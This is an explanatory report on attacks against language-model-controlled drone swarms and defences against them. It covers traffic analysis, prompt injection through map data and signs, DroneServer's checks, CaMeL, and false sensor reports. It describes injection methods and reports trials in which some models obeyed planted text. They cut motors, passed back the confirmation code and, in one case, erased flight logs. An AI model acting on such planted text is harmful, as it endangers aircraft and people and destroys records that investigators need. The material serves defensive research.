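Nobody appears to have published a test of Whisper Leak, or any similar attack, on traffic between a language model and drones. A swarm differs from a chatbot in ways that could make such an attack easier or harder.

The defender loses little by turning streaming off. Streaming lets people read an answer as it is generated, but a tool server cannot act until it has the whole tool call. Microsoft recommends non-streaming models to users concerned about privacy. An eavesdropper would still see the total size of each reply and each request, and requests grow as the mission's history gets longer.

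An agent's work follows regular patterns that an eavesdropper can exploit. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* that tool calls leave recognisable pauses and bursts in the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent. Their classifier distinguished five kinds of agent behaviour with 94.1% accuracy. An attacker would need examples to train such a classifier, but DroneServer is open source, so anyone could build a copy and record its traffic in simulation.

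In the test closest to a swarm, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, assigned tasks from ten categories, such as coding, bargaining and contract analysis, to teams of two to five software agents. An observer who saw only the size, timing and direction of encrypted packets between the agents and the model identified the category about 86% of the time when a central planner coordinated the team and 85% when the agents communicated directly. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was still 78% and 66.5%, respectively.

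Hiding packet sizes would not have stopped the eavesdropper. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all size-based features, the classifier still reached 54 to 59% from the timing of the agents' activity. Changing how the agents coordinated was more disruptive. A classifier trained on one arrangement fell from 83% to 52% when tested on the other.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a real swarm. All the agents used one small model on the researchers' own server, no real network disturbed the timing, and every task came from a category the classifier had been trained on. Coding and bargaining also differ more than two drone missions might. A crop survey and a search for a missing person could be harder to tell apart, since both may consist of flying back and forth over a field.

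Sending data at a constant rate would hide much of the pattern, but *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) puts the extra bandwidth at more than 100% and argues that no system built for efficiency can eliminate the leak. That much extra traffic may be acceptable on an office cable but too much for a satellite connection in the field.

### Keeping the mission from the model provider

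TLS protects a request only until it reaches the provider, which has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The operator must then trust the provider's staff, storage and security. Ramos Silva and Burke reached seven of their models through a broker that resells access to many providers. An operator who uses such a service must trust the broker as well.

Ayana and Huang (2025), in *PrivLLMSwarm*, propose secure multi-party computation, in which several computers run a calculation together without any of them seeing the data. The drone converts its camera images to text and splits the text, in numerical form, into random-looking shares. For a number x, the shares satisfy

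x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ (mod p)

where p is a large prime and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Take p = 101 and x = 42. The shares could be 17, 88 and 38, which add up to 143 and leave a remainder of 42. Each of three parties holds two of the shares. A party with 17 and 88 learns nothing about x, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 100.

The parties can add two hidden numbers by each adding its own shares, but they must exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model performs many multiplications. Ayana and Huang therefore used GPT-2 Base, a very small model from 2019, and replaced some of its internal functions with simpler ones.

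The scheme was tested with two to four simulated drones. Commands generated under it had an average similarity of 0.90 to the reference commands, compared with 0.95 for an unprotected model. The similarity score measures closeness in meaning rather than the share of correct commands, so an order with the wrong altitude might still score well. Human reviewers judged 94% of 500 commands appropriate.

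It is less clear how much time PrivLLMSwarm adds. Ayana and Huang's comparison lists 417.7 milliseconds for PrivLLMSwarm and 15.2 for the unprotected model, a 27-fold slowdown. Elsewhere they give 417.7 milliseconds as the time to encrypt one image and 15.4 for a text command, so the two figures in the comparison may not measure the same thing. Computation for the whole swarm took 521 milliseconds with two drones and 1,041 with four, while the data exchanged rose from 864 to 1,726 kilobytes. If that growth continued, ten drones would need about 2.6 seconds and 4.3 megabytes. Energy use rose by 28%. All three parties were programs communicating over local network interfaces, so radio links would add further delay.

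Contrary to Ayana and Huang's claim, the scheme does not withstand collusion between two parties, because any two of them together hold all three shares and can add them up. The scheme also assumes that every party follows the procedure and at most tries to learn from the data it receives. A party that altered its shares might change the command a drone receives. One of the simplified functions, as printed, is also far from the original. For an input of −2 it gives −1, where the true value is about −0.05. Either the formula contains a misprint or the reported quality loss of under 2% is doubtful.

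Running the model on the operator's own computer is simpler. No other company receives the prompt, and there is no internet traffic to the model for an eavesdropper to analyse. The laptop models in the DroneServer study had up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with roughly 0.1 billion in GPT-2 Base, so the usual objection that laptop models fly missions badly is not a reason to choose GPT-2 Base instead. An operator who is satisfied with GPT-2 Base can run it privately on a laptop without multi-party computation. PrivLLMSwarm makes more sense when organisations that do not trust one another have to combine their data, such as several agencies responding to the same disaster.

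A local model can still leak information if a tablet or drone connects to it by radio. One study quoted in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* ran tests that included vLLM, a common program for hosting models. The attacker looked for traces of a technique that speeds up a model's answers and identified, with over 75% accuracy, which of 50 prompts a user had sent. When the answers were more random, accuracy fell as low as 24% for one version of the technique.

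### Optical links

Drones can also communicate by light. An optical beam is much narrower than a typical radio signal, so it is harder to jam, and an eavesdropper has to get into or very near its path. According to a Hoover Institution note, some drones already carry optical equipment, mainly for links to the ground, while links between drones are at an early stage of development. The note also suggests a cheaper arrangement in which one expensive drone directs many simple ones that carry only optical receivers. The simple drones could take orders without revealing themselves by radio, but they would have no optical way to report back, so a language model in command would receive no confirmation that they had carried out its orders.

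## Can text arriving over a link make the model give a harmful command?

Text arriving over a link can make the model give a harmful command. In simulation, text planted in the input of several language models made them order a drone to shut off its motors, and the surrounding software carried out the order. Fixed limits on altitude and position held in every trial, whatever the model commanded, so the main danger is a harmful command that those limits allow.

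### How instructions get in with the data

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an outside source and waits for the agent to fetch them. *PIPETTE* (2026) contrasts this with a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and the model only has to refuse. An indirect injection is harder to handle because the operator's request is legitimate, so the agent must ignore the planted instruction and still use the genuine data around it.

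Suppose the agent inspecting the north fence looks up the site on a map service, and someone has added an instruction to the site's public description. The connection's certificate and encryption work as intended, so the planted text arrives intact. If the model follows the instruction, the tool server signs the resulting command like any other.

Any other tool result that contains text could carry an instruction in the same way, as could a message from a ground team or from an agent on another drone. Text can also reach the model without crossing a link. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes attacks that use signs, which the model reads through a camera. The attacks succeeded up to 95.5% of the time when a simulated drone had to track an object, and they also worked on a small robotic car inside a university building.

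Models are vulnerable because everything they read enters a single context. This includes both the operator's request and the results of tool calls, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. Markers separate the parts, but the model processes them as one sequence, and nothing forces it to give the operator's words more authority.

SQL injection, an older attack, slips commands into a database query, and programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that a language model has no such separation. It recommends treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection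 risks*, the agency also warned that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

### PINA: attacks on navigation agents

*PINA* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that writes and improves injections against route-planning agents. It assumes the attacker cannot see inside the target but can add text to its input and build a similar agent to practise on. The program tries a piece of text on the practice agent, scores how much worse the route becomes, and uses the score to revise the text. After several rounds, the attacker uses the best version on the real target.

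They tested it on two agents, one that navigates buildings and one that plans outdoor drone flights. An attack counted as successful if the mission failed.

| Target | Best of four simpler attacks | PINA |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor agent with GPT-3.5 | 50% | 75% |
| Indoor agent with GPT-4 | 50% | 75% |
| Outdoor drone agent | 84.6% | 100% |

The attacks were designed to disrupt the agent's route. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether attackers could send the agent to a place they chose, which would be harder.

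The outdoor result is more convincing. The drone agent followed its reference path exactly without an attack, but strayed far from it under attack. The indoor agent performed poorly even without an attack. With GPT-3.5, it scored 14.3 on a measure of success and efficiency that normally runs to 100, and PINA lowered this to 3.6. Its largest distance from the reference path rose only from 8.5 to 8.8.

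Liu and colleagues also tried a simple defence, putting a reminder of the original goal before each instruction. This reduced PINA's success rate against the indoor agent from 75% to 68.8%. The main indoor results are all close to multiples of one sixteenth, so each may rest on as few as 16 runs, in which case the reduction amounts to one fewer successful run.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also several generations old. The DroneServer trials used newer models and real autopilot software, and tested what happens after the model follows the planted text.

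### The server's checks, in order

DroneServer puts every tool call through the same sequence of checks before it sends anything to the aircraft:

1. Client and permission: has the calling program logged in, and may it use this tool?
2. State: does the aircraft's current state allow the command?
3. Criticality: how dangerous is the command? Cutting the motors, disarming in the air and erasing the logs all belong to the class that needs confirmation.
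4. Rate: has the client made too many such calls recently?
5. Confirmation code: if the command needs a code, has the client supplied the right one?
6. Bounds: are the altitude, speed and coordinates within limits?
7. Geofence: does the destination, or every point of an uploaded mission, lie inside the permitted zone?
8. Preconditions: is everything else in place that this command requires?

No code or argument overrides the bounds or the geofence. If the checking software itself fails, it blocks the call.

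When the server refuses a command, it states which rule the command broke and suggests a fix, so the model can try again. This seems to work well, as the main group of models still passed 22 of the 27 routine-mission trials in which the server refused at least one command.

The server applies fewer checks to commands that bring the aircraft to safety. An emergency stop that lands the drone or sends it home needs no code and has no rate limit. When telemetry is out of date, the server refuses commands that start motion but still allows those that recover the aircraft. This is sensible, since a safety check should not keep a failing drone in the air, but it also means an attacker could end a mission early by planting text that tells the model to land.

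### The injection trials

Ramos Silva and Burke tested models with a planted instruction to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. They put it into the model's input themselves, so the trials measure how models respond to such text rather than how easily an attacker could deliver it over a link.

The main group had eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, counting one model twice because it flew both with and without reasoning. Each was to be tested with the planted text five times on simulated ArduPilot and five times on simulated PX4. A few models outside the main group were also tested with it, as was one model controlling a real quadcopter.

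| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, reasoning off | Cut the motors in all ten trials and also erased the logs in six |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning on | Refused every time |
| GPT-5.2 | Cut the motors in one ArduPilot trial, then refused to climb or erase the logs |
| The other eight models in the main group | Carried out no destructive command |
| Qwen3-235B-thinking, reached through a broker | Cut the motors |
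| gemma-4-e4b, on a laptop | Cut the motors |
| One model on a real quadcopter | Refused, and the aircraft never armed |

In the main group, the models cut the motors only of aircraft that were on the ground and disarmed, so nothing moved. The erased logs were a real loss because an investigator would need them to reconstruct an attack. Cutting a quadcopter's motors in flight would make it fall, but the trials did not test whether the same models would do so.

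Reasoning protected Grok 4.20, but it is not a dependable defence, because the Qwen model also reasons before it answers and still cut the motors. Model size did not determine the outcome either, since the Qwen model has 235 billion parameters and the Gemma model has 4 billion.

The server's altitude limit blocked the climb to 5,000 metres whenever a model requested it, and the rate limit stopped models from repeating destructive calls without pause.

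In its only failure, GPT-5.2 used an emergency stop in a mode that cuts the motors. The server should have required confirmation for this but did not at the time. Ramos Silva and Burke first scored the trial as a pass because the missing check was their own mistake. They later changed the score to a failure and added the check.

### Why the confirmation code failed

The confirmation step works like this:

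1. The model asks to cut the motors.
2. The server holds the command back. It returns a message that explains the consequence in plain words and contains a random one-time code. It also warns the model to stop if the idea for the command came from material it had read.
3. If the model repeats the request with the code, the server carries it out.

The code in the server's message expires quickly and works only for the same client, command and arguments. A forger who has not received that message has to invent a code, so the forged request fails. The server rejected every invented code in the trials, including one supplied by the planted text. Requiring a code also gives a model that requests a motor cut by accident a chance to stop.

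None of this restrains a manipulated model, because the server sends the code to that same model. The code proves only that the caller can read the server's replies. Grok 4.20 without reasoning, the Qwen model and the Gemma model all read the code and returned it, and the server accepted the command.

The step would be even weaker in code mode, where the model writes a short program that makes the tool calls. Ramos Silva and Burke point out that such a program could receive the code and send it back without the model reading the warning. They did not test this.

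### The geofence trials

In another mission, the eleven models received an order to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the geofence. The order was part of the mission and not planted text, but the geofence depends only on the destination, so it applies equally to planted orders.

No aircraft left the permitted zone in any of the 110 trials. The model declined the order and sent no command in 48 trials, and the server blocked the command it sent in each of the other 62. Relying on the models alone would therefore have failed in more than half of the trials.

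Ramos Silva and Burke flew the same mission through MAVLinkMCP, the open-source server from which they developed DroneServer. MAVLinkMCP has no geofence, and the aircraft left the zone in 9 of 30 trials. The missing geofence is the obvious explanation, though the two servers also differ in other ways, such as the number of tools they offer.

They also tested the fence on a real quadcopter in a netted cage. A script commanded the quadcopter to fly to a point 30 metres outside the fence. The server rejected the command, and the quadcopter held its position and then landed normally.

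The 62 refusals provide less evidence than 62 varied tests would, because a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same input and every trial used a destination that was plainly out of bounds. They show that the fence was connected properly and that no model got past it. They provide little evidence about harder cases near the boundary.

### What the fixed limits leave open

Ramos Silva and Burke wrote and ran all the tests themselves. In all 29 cases designed to attack or misuse the server, it behaved as they had specified. An outside team might have thought of other cases, and nobody has mathematically proved that the checks work for every input. Testing had already revealed another fault, in which the altitude check could have hidden a geofence breach. They fixed it on 19 August 2026, eight days after the first scored trial.

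Like the study's other safety results, these also assume a private network without intruders and correct telemetry.

The fence is a line on a map, and a separate rule sets the maximum altitude. Together they cannot describe a zone where the safe height changes from place to place, such as one where a drone has to stay above a roof and then pass below a power line.

The largest gap is that the checks can miss harmful commands within the permitted zone. A model that has followed planted text could make a drone land on a road inside the fence, hover over a crowd or skip the stretch of fence where someone is breaking in. Each command would pass if its height, speed and destination were within limits. The model could also send two drones to the same point, and none of the listed checks compares one drone's destination with another's.

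One planted text can also affect more aircraft in a swarm. If a single agent commands ten drones, all ten take orders from the model that read the text.

### Filters and vague requests

One defence is to remove planted instructions before the model sees them. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on agents that handle tasks such as banking, messaging and travel. One filter, PIGuard, deletes sentences that resemble injected instructions and stopped all the standard attacks on an agent running GPT-4o mini. When an attacking program could revise its text after learning which attempts had worked, 28% of the attacks succeeded. PIGuard and a similar filter also removed material the agents needed, which reduced the number of tasks they completed by between a quarter and a half.

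A test on a fixed set of texts may show that a defence stops nearly all injections, but it is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who tries again with different texts.

The success of an injection also depends on how the operator words the request. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much they leave to outside content. With no defence and the standard attack, injections against GPT-4o mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user spelled out the whole task, 63.9% when the agent had to look up a detail, and 87.5% when the agent had to take its instructions from outside content. The last figure rests on only 24 cases, but the pattern is plausible, because an unexpected order stands out less when the agent has been told to find its orders in a document.

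The command "fly to these coordinates" fully specifies a drone's task. With "fly to the nearest hospital", a map service determines the destination, and with "carry out the jobs on today's list", whoever can edit the list determines almost everything the drone does.

### Separating instructions from data

A stronger approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models for this. On the hospital mission, it would work roughly as follows:

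1. A privileged model sees only the operator's request. It writes a short program: ask the map service for the nearest hospital, extract its coordinates, fly there and return.
2. A quarantined model reads the map service's reply and extracts the coordinates. It cannot call any tools.
3. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks where every argument came from and whether the written policies allow a value from that source.

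If the map service's reply contains an instruction to cut the motors, only the quarantined model reads it. That model has no tools, and the program contains no step that cuts the motors, so the instruction has no effect. The attacker can still change the coordinates in the reply, which the drone needs for its mission. A policy could forbid destinations from a map service, but then the drone could not fly the mission, so CaMeL would still need a geofence.

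Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences overall. Rewording an injection does not help the attacker as long as CaMeL's policies are correct. But CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models, and it needs policies written for each kind of work. Ma and colleagues did not test it on a second set of tasks because of the policies it would have needed. Earlier researchers had tested CaMeL on that set and recorded no successful attacks, but also no completed tasks.

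*IPIGuard* (2025) describes a related design that determines which tools a task requires before the agent reads any outside data, then restricts the agent to that plan. This restriction is a problem for drones because good decisions often depend on what a drone finds. A plan can include a foreseeable choice, such as irrigating a field only if the ground sensors report dry soil. It is harder to plan for one drone turning back early and leaving its work to the others.

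Wang, Li and colleagues argue that most tests miss this problem because their tasks are fully specified in advance, which makes defences that block outside information look better than they are. They tested eight defences on tasks that depend on such information, and none combined strong security, usefulness and speed. Defences that restrict the agent's actions use up to three times as much computation as an unprotected agent. If the delay also tripled, a drone flying at 5 metres per second would travel more than 45 metres during a median step by the slowest model in the DroneServer study.

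### Checking commands against physics

*IPI²* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence specifically for drone agents. The defence relies on physical invariants, which are relationships that must hold in the physical world even when a text contradicts them. For example, a drone with a top speed of 15 metres per second cannot be more than 150 metres from where it was ten seconds ago.

Software can check text against the drone's measurements. Suppose planted text claims that the battery is almost empty and the drone must land at once, but the measured voltage is normal and the drone took off two minutes ago. The check could expose the false claim without recognising it as an injection, so better wording would not help the attacker. However, the check may fail if the measurements are wrong.

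Checks against physical invariants also can't determine whether a command is wanted, because flying to the wrong field is as physically plausible as flying to the right one. They can catch a false claim about the aircraft or an impossible manoeuvre, but an instruction that makes no physical claim, such as an order to skip part of an inspection, would pass.

### Asking a person

Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the operator's confirmation has to travel on a channel the model can neither read nor write to. They suggest a button for the operator to press but have not built one. When the model requests a motor cutoff, the server would prompt the operator to confirm it, and the model could not send any message that would count as pressing the button.

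For human confirmation to work, the server should write the confirmation question itself, based on the command it is about to send. Otherwise, a manipulated model could describe a motor cut as routine maintenance. The display also has to be separate from the host application, because an intruder in that application could change the wording or press the confirmation button.

Wang, Li and colleagues note that every defence involving a person adds delay. A few seconds hardly matter before erasing a log, but an operator can't approve every movement of ten drones. People also tend to approve without reading when they are asked too often. The button therefore suits a few rare and irreversible commands, and it would not catch a subtle change of route inside the fence.

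A simpler defense for some commands is to withhold them from the model. Of DroneServer's 98 tools, 39 were never called by any model in the scored trials. On the real aircraft, a safety pilot held a radio switch that cut the motors without going through the server or the model. When a person holds such a switch, the model has little need for a motor-cutting tool, and if the server always refuses that command from the model, planted text cannot trigger it.

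## Can false sensor reports steer the model without any instruction?

A language model that ignores every planted instruction can still make bad decisions if the figures it reads are false. In a simulated swarm, altered sensor reports containing only numbers roughly tripled data loss. Ordinary software can catch most false reports by checking whether they are physically plausible and match the drones' own records. In the same simulation, however, rejecting the false reports increased the losses until the researchers also changed what the system did after a rejection.

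### An attack made only of numbers

Drones can collect data from ground sensors that no network reaches. Each sensor stores its readings as packets in a buffer until a drone comes close enough to collect them, and it loses new packets once the buffer is full. *LLM-Enabled In-Context Learning for Data Collection Scheduling in UAV-assisted Sensor Networks* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to choose which sensor each drone visits, based on the length of each sensor's queue and the quality of its radio channel. In simulation, the model lost about 56% fewer packets than a scheduler that always favoured the strongest signal.

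They also attacked their own scheduler by adding a misleading example to the task description, which led the model to favour sensors with poor signals. This was still a kind of injection, because the attacker had to insert hostile text into the model's input.

The priority manipulation attack, which Emami and colleagues analysed in a 2026 study of swarms built around a language model, changes sensor figures without altering the text. The model reads three figures for each sensor: its backlog of packets, its remaining energy, and its path loss (how much the radio signal weakens on the way to the drone). A sensor looks urgent if it has a large backlog, little energy left and a low path loss. The attacker chooses some sensors to promote and others to suppress, then multiplies or divides their figures by a factor κ.

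| Figure | Promoted sensor | Suppressed sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | Multiplied by κ | Divided by κ |
| Remaining energy | Divided by κ | Multiplied by κ |
| Path loss | Divided by κ | Multiplied by κ |

With κ = 3, a sensor holding 6 packets reports 18, while one close to overflowing with 45 packets reports 15. Given these reports, it is reasonable for the model to send the drone to the wrong place. A filter that deletes suspicious sentences doesn't help because the reports contain none. Separating instructions from data, as CaMeL does, doesn't help either, because the false figures are data that the model needs for its task.

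In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) fed false laser range readings to a language model that steered a simulated ground robot. The robot's software presented the readings to the model as the current state of its surroundings. In all 30 runs of each of three variants, the model acted on them, turning away from an obstacle that did not exist or stopping when the way ahead was clear. Dorzhiev acknowledges that an attacker with this much access could have driven the wheels directly, and that authentication between the robot's programs would have kept the attacker out. The experiment tested this kind of attack on only one model, which showed no sign of checking the readings against anything else before it acted.

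### Why two studies measured such different damage

In *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026) repeated the priority manipulation attack and built a defence against it. Three of the seven researchers had also worked on the original study.

The simulated swarm has three drones and 20 sensors in a square 100 metres on a side. A mission lasts 30 rounds of five seconds each. In each round, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model running on a single desktop graphics card, assigns every drone to one sensor. Each sensor has a buffer that holds 60 packets. An average of 2.6 new packets, and at most four, arrive at a sensor per round, and a successful drone visit removes 24.

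A mission's score is the number of packets lost to full buffers plus the number of failed transmissions, each counted as one packet, so lower is better. A sensor that starts with 21 packets and gets no visit fills its buffer after about 15 rounds and then loses every packet that arrives, which raises the score.

Without an attack, the average mission used 39.9 packets. Under an attack with κ = 3 and no defence, it used 125.0, 3.13 times as many. About 1,560 packets arrive at the sensors during a mission, so the attack raised usage from under 3% of that traffic to 8%.

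The original study reported 14.2 times the clean cost. The two figures are not comparable because the studies used the same scenario but different schedulers. Homaei and colleagues also ran the attack against a scheduler that follows a fixed rule, and its cost rose 13.8 times, close to the original result. They conclude that the larger figure reflects "a greedier scheduler rather than a stronger attack". A scheduler that follows reported values more strictly is easier to mislead with false ones.

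The ratio also depends heavily on how little the swarm loses in normal conditions. When the researchers varied the quality of the radio links under the fixed rule, the ratio ranged from 6.4 to 52.5:

| Radio links | Cost without attack | Cost with attack | Ratio | Extra packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 79.5 | 511.7 | 6.4 | 432 |
| As in the main test | 34.4 | 473.5 | 13.8 | 439 |
| Best | 8.2 | 432.6 | 52.5 | 424 |

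The attack did almost the same damage in packets each time. A ratio such as "14 times the cost" therefore depends as much on the clean runs as on the attack, and the number of extra packets is a better guide. That number was about 439 for the fixed rule and 85 for the language model.

### Five layers and the attackers they face

Homaei and colleagues surrounded the model with five layers of ordinary software. They gave each new attacker the means to get past the earlier layers, because the first layer would have stopped a weak attacker and left the others untested.

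| Layer | What it does | Attacker it faces |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity gate | Checks a tag, a counter and the physical range of each figure | Alters reports on their way to the model, without the key |
| Signal and energy check | Compares path loss and energy with predictions | Controls the module that writes and signs the reports |
| Queue check | Tests whether the backlog could have changed as reported | Controls the same module but alters only the backlog |
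| Neglect limit | Redirects a drone when a sensor has waited too long | Knows the checks and stays within them |
| Log and fallback | Records each decision and replaces the model when rejections persist | Any attacker who keeps triggering rejections |

The tag is a message authentication code, like the one on a signed command link, and the counter prevents replay. Neither helps if the attacker controls the module that holds the key.

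The range test uses the geometry of the site. For a drone 100 metres above this field, the path loss must lie between 73.4 and 97.2 decibels. Dividing even the highest value by three gives about 32 decibels, which no sensor there could produce, so the original attack at full strength was less plausible than it looked. Homaei and colleagues had to widen the range slightly because measurement noise would have put 23% of genuine path-loss readings outside the exact limits.

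A range check can't catch every false report, because a real backlog or battery level can be close to zero. An attacker can make a crowded sensor look idle, or a well-charged one look drained, with values inside the allowed range. When the attacker controlled the reporting module and adjusted the other figures to match, the integrity gate made no measurable difference. Cost rose to 3.16 times its attack-free level with the gate and 3.13 times with no defence.

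The signal and energy check tests reports against information that the module doesn't control. Software can predict the path loss from the drones' planned routes and the sensors' fixed positions. It can predict a sensor's energy by subtracting the energy needed for idling and transmitting from the previous reading. The check also adds up the energy differences over five rounds, so an attacker can't shift the figure a little at a time.

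How far may a reading stray before the software rejects it? Homaei and colleagues wanted at most one false alarm per 100 rounds from the path-loss comparison. With 20 sensors, each reading must then stay within the threshold with a probability of

0.99^(1/20) ≈ 0.9995.

For normally distributed noise, this corresponds to 3.48 standard deviations. One standard deviation is 0.5 decibels, so the threshold is 3.48 × 0.5 = 1.74 decibels. Trial missions without an attack gave a threshold of 1.79 decibels, which the researchers raised to 1.88 by adding a 5% margin. They used this threshold to predict the attack strength at which detection would reach 100%, and the prediction was correct.

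The neglect limit applies when the model's plan would leave a sensor waiting longer than 18 rounds. The software then takes a drone off another sensor and sends it to the longest-waiting sensor within reach. This correction relies on the record of past visits, so false reports can't influence it. In attack-free trial missions, no sensor waited longer than 18 rounds, while under attack some were never visited. A limit of 14 rounds would have acted more often under attack, but also in about 6% of attack-free rounds.

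A companion rule caps the share of visits that any two sensors may receive. It was never triggered, because the attack changed which sensors the drones neglected but left the visits about as spread out as before.

Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so an intruder who rewrites an old entry breaks the chain. The fallback takes over when the software has flagged more than 60% of recent rounds. It multiplies each sensor's waiting time by its backlog in the last accepted report, and serves the highest-scoring sensors within reach. The fallback uses neither a language model nor the current report.

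All five layers together took about 0.13 milliseconds of the five seconds available per round. In attack-free missions, they raised the cost by 2.7%.

### The queue check, worked through

No independent measurement of a sensor's backlog exists, but backlogs obey simple bookkeeping:

new backlog = old backlog − packets collected + packets arrived

The drones keep receipts for the packets they collect. Software can use these receipts and two successive reports to calculate how many packets must have arrived between the reports. The result has to be between zero and four.

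If a sensor actually holds 30 packets, and a drone collects 24 while 3 more arrive, 9 remain. An attacker who triples every backlog report would report 90 packets before the visit and 27 after. Since the drone took only 24, 66 of the reported 90 should remain. The reports therefore imply 27 − 66 = −39 arrivals, which is impossible, so the software rejects the second report.

In general, if *a* packets really arrive and the attacker multiplies each backlog by κ, then

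implied arrivals = κ*a* − 24(κ − 1).

For κ = 3 this is 3*a* − 48, which is −36 even when the maximum of four packets arrives.

In this example the range test would have caught the false data first, because no buffer holds 90 packets. The queue check is more useful against smaller alterations. If the attacker only doubled the backlog, the reports would read 60 and then 18, both within the range. The implied arrivals would be 18 − 36 = −18, so the queue check would still reject the reports.

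To find the largest inflation that can survive a visit, require that the implied arrivals are not negative:

κ*a* − 24(κ − 1) ≥ 0
κ(24 − *a*) ≤ 24
κ ≤ 24 / (24 − *a*)

The right-hand side is largest when *a* = 4, which gives 24/20 = 1.2. In a round with the average 2.6 arrivals, the limit is about 1.12.

This derivation assumes that the sensor held at least 24 packets, because the formula counts every successful visit as collecting 24. Suppose only 20 were waiting and the attacker inflates the reports by a factor of 1.25. The sensor reports 25 packets before the visit and, after four new arrivals, 5. The formula subtracts 24 from 25, leaving 1, and so calculates 5 − 1 = 4 arrivals, which the check accepts. The 1.2 limit is therefore slightly less strict than Homaei and colleagues present it, at least for sensors that are nearly empty.

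Between visits, the implied arrivals equal κ*a*, which must not exceed four. When four packets actually arrive, as happens in 26% of cases in the simulator, any inflation breaks the limit. An attacker therefore gains little time by inflating the backlog only slightly. In trial runs with a backlog inflated by just 5%, the check rejected 59% of rounds, so the first rejection would typically come within two rounds.

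The check depends on the receipts, which travel over the swarm's control link rather than through the reporting module. An attacker who could falsify both the backlog and the receipts could make the totals match.

In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to pedestrian counters in Melbourne, where people who enter a street junction must also leave it. Adding this rule reduced the worst distortion an attacker could cause by 54% when the attacker controlled one counter, but by only 19% when the attacker controlled a third of them. How much a conservation law limits false data therefore depends on how many of the figures the attacker can change together.

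### Why catching the attack made things worse

Homaei and colleagues ran 30 missions for each combination of attacker and defence. Every combination faced the same 30 random sequences of arrivals and radio conditions, so chance differences between missions largely cancel out. The last column shows the share of rounds in which all three drones went where the attacker intended. A random plan would match the attacker's once in 8,000 rounds.

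| Attacker | Active defences | Cost in packets | Times the clean cost | Rounds matching the attacker's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.9 | 1.00 | – |
| None | All five | 41.0 | 1.03 | – |
| Alters reports in transit | None | 125.0 | 3.13 | 6.6% |
| Alters reports in transit | Integrity gate | 224.0 | 5.61 | 0.1% |
| Alters reports in transit | Integrity gate and fallback | 89.4 | 2.24 | 0.2% |
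| Alters reports in transit | Neglect limit | 93.1 | 2.33 | 6.9% |
| Alters reports in transit | Integrity gate and neglect limit | 165.5 | 4.14 | 0.0% |
| Controls the reporting module | Integrity gate | 126.4 | 3.16 | 7.0% |
| Controls the reporting module | Integrity gate, signal and energy check | 220.1 | 5.51 | 0.2% |
| Controls the reporting module | All five | 89.6 | 2.24 | 0.2% |
| Alters only the backlog | All five | 40.9 | 1.02 | 0.1% |
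| Stays within the limits, using a copy of the model | All five | 43.2 | 1.08 | 0.1% |
| Edits the agent's memory | All five | 38.0 | 0.95 | 1.6% |

The integrity gate caught every altered report and removed nearly all of the attacker's control over the schedule, but the cost rose from 3.13 to 5.61 times the clean cost. The signal and energy check had the same effect on the attacker who controlled the reporting module.

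The cause was the system's rule of replacing each rejected report with the last one it had accepted, which Homaei and colleagues kept from the original design. The rule is harmless if one report goes missing. But the attack covered 29 of the 30 rounds, so no new report got through, and the model kept planning from the state of the field at the start. A sensor that a drone had just emptied still looked as full as before, and one that was about to overflow looked no more urgent.

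The false reports were probably more useful than the frozen one because they were still partly accurate. The attacker did not change the figures for some sensors, and even a tripled backlog figure falls when a drone empties the sensor.

An attacker who wants only to disrupt the mission therefore doesn't need to forge convincing reports. Corrupting every report so that the gate rejects it would stop the model's picture of the situation from updating in the same way, and would do more damage than a successful deception.

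The fallback reduced the cost to 2.24 times the clean cost, but it was in control for 93% of the mission, so the swarm flew almost entirely without its language model. The neglect limit alone did about as well, at 2.33, although it detects nothing and left the attacker's control intact. It removed 37.5% of the extra cost only by ensuring that no sensor waited too long. Adding the integrity gate raised the cost to 4.14 because the frozen report did more harm than the neglect limit could repair.

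The length of the attack matters too. When the attacker who controlled the reporting module started a third of the way through the mission, the cost with all five layers was 1.48 times the clean cost rather than 2.24 times.

A drone can detect an attack on its own sensors and still fail to recover from it. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier recovery method on a real drone in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*. When the method detected an attack, it ignored all the drone's sensors and estimated the drone's state from past data. The attack had affected only two of five sensors, but without the other three the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 and later landed 15 metres from its target. Their own system, DeLorean, identifies the sensors under attack and replaces only those readings. It recovered the vehicle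 in 93% of cases in tests on four real and two simulated vehicles.

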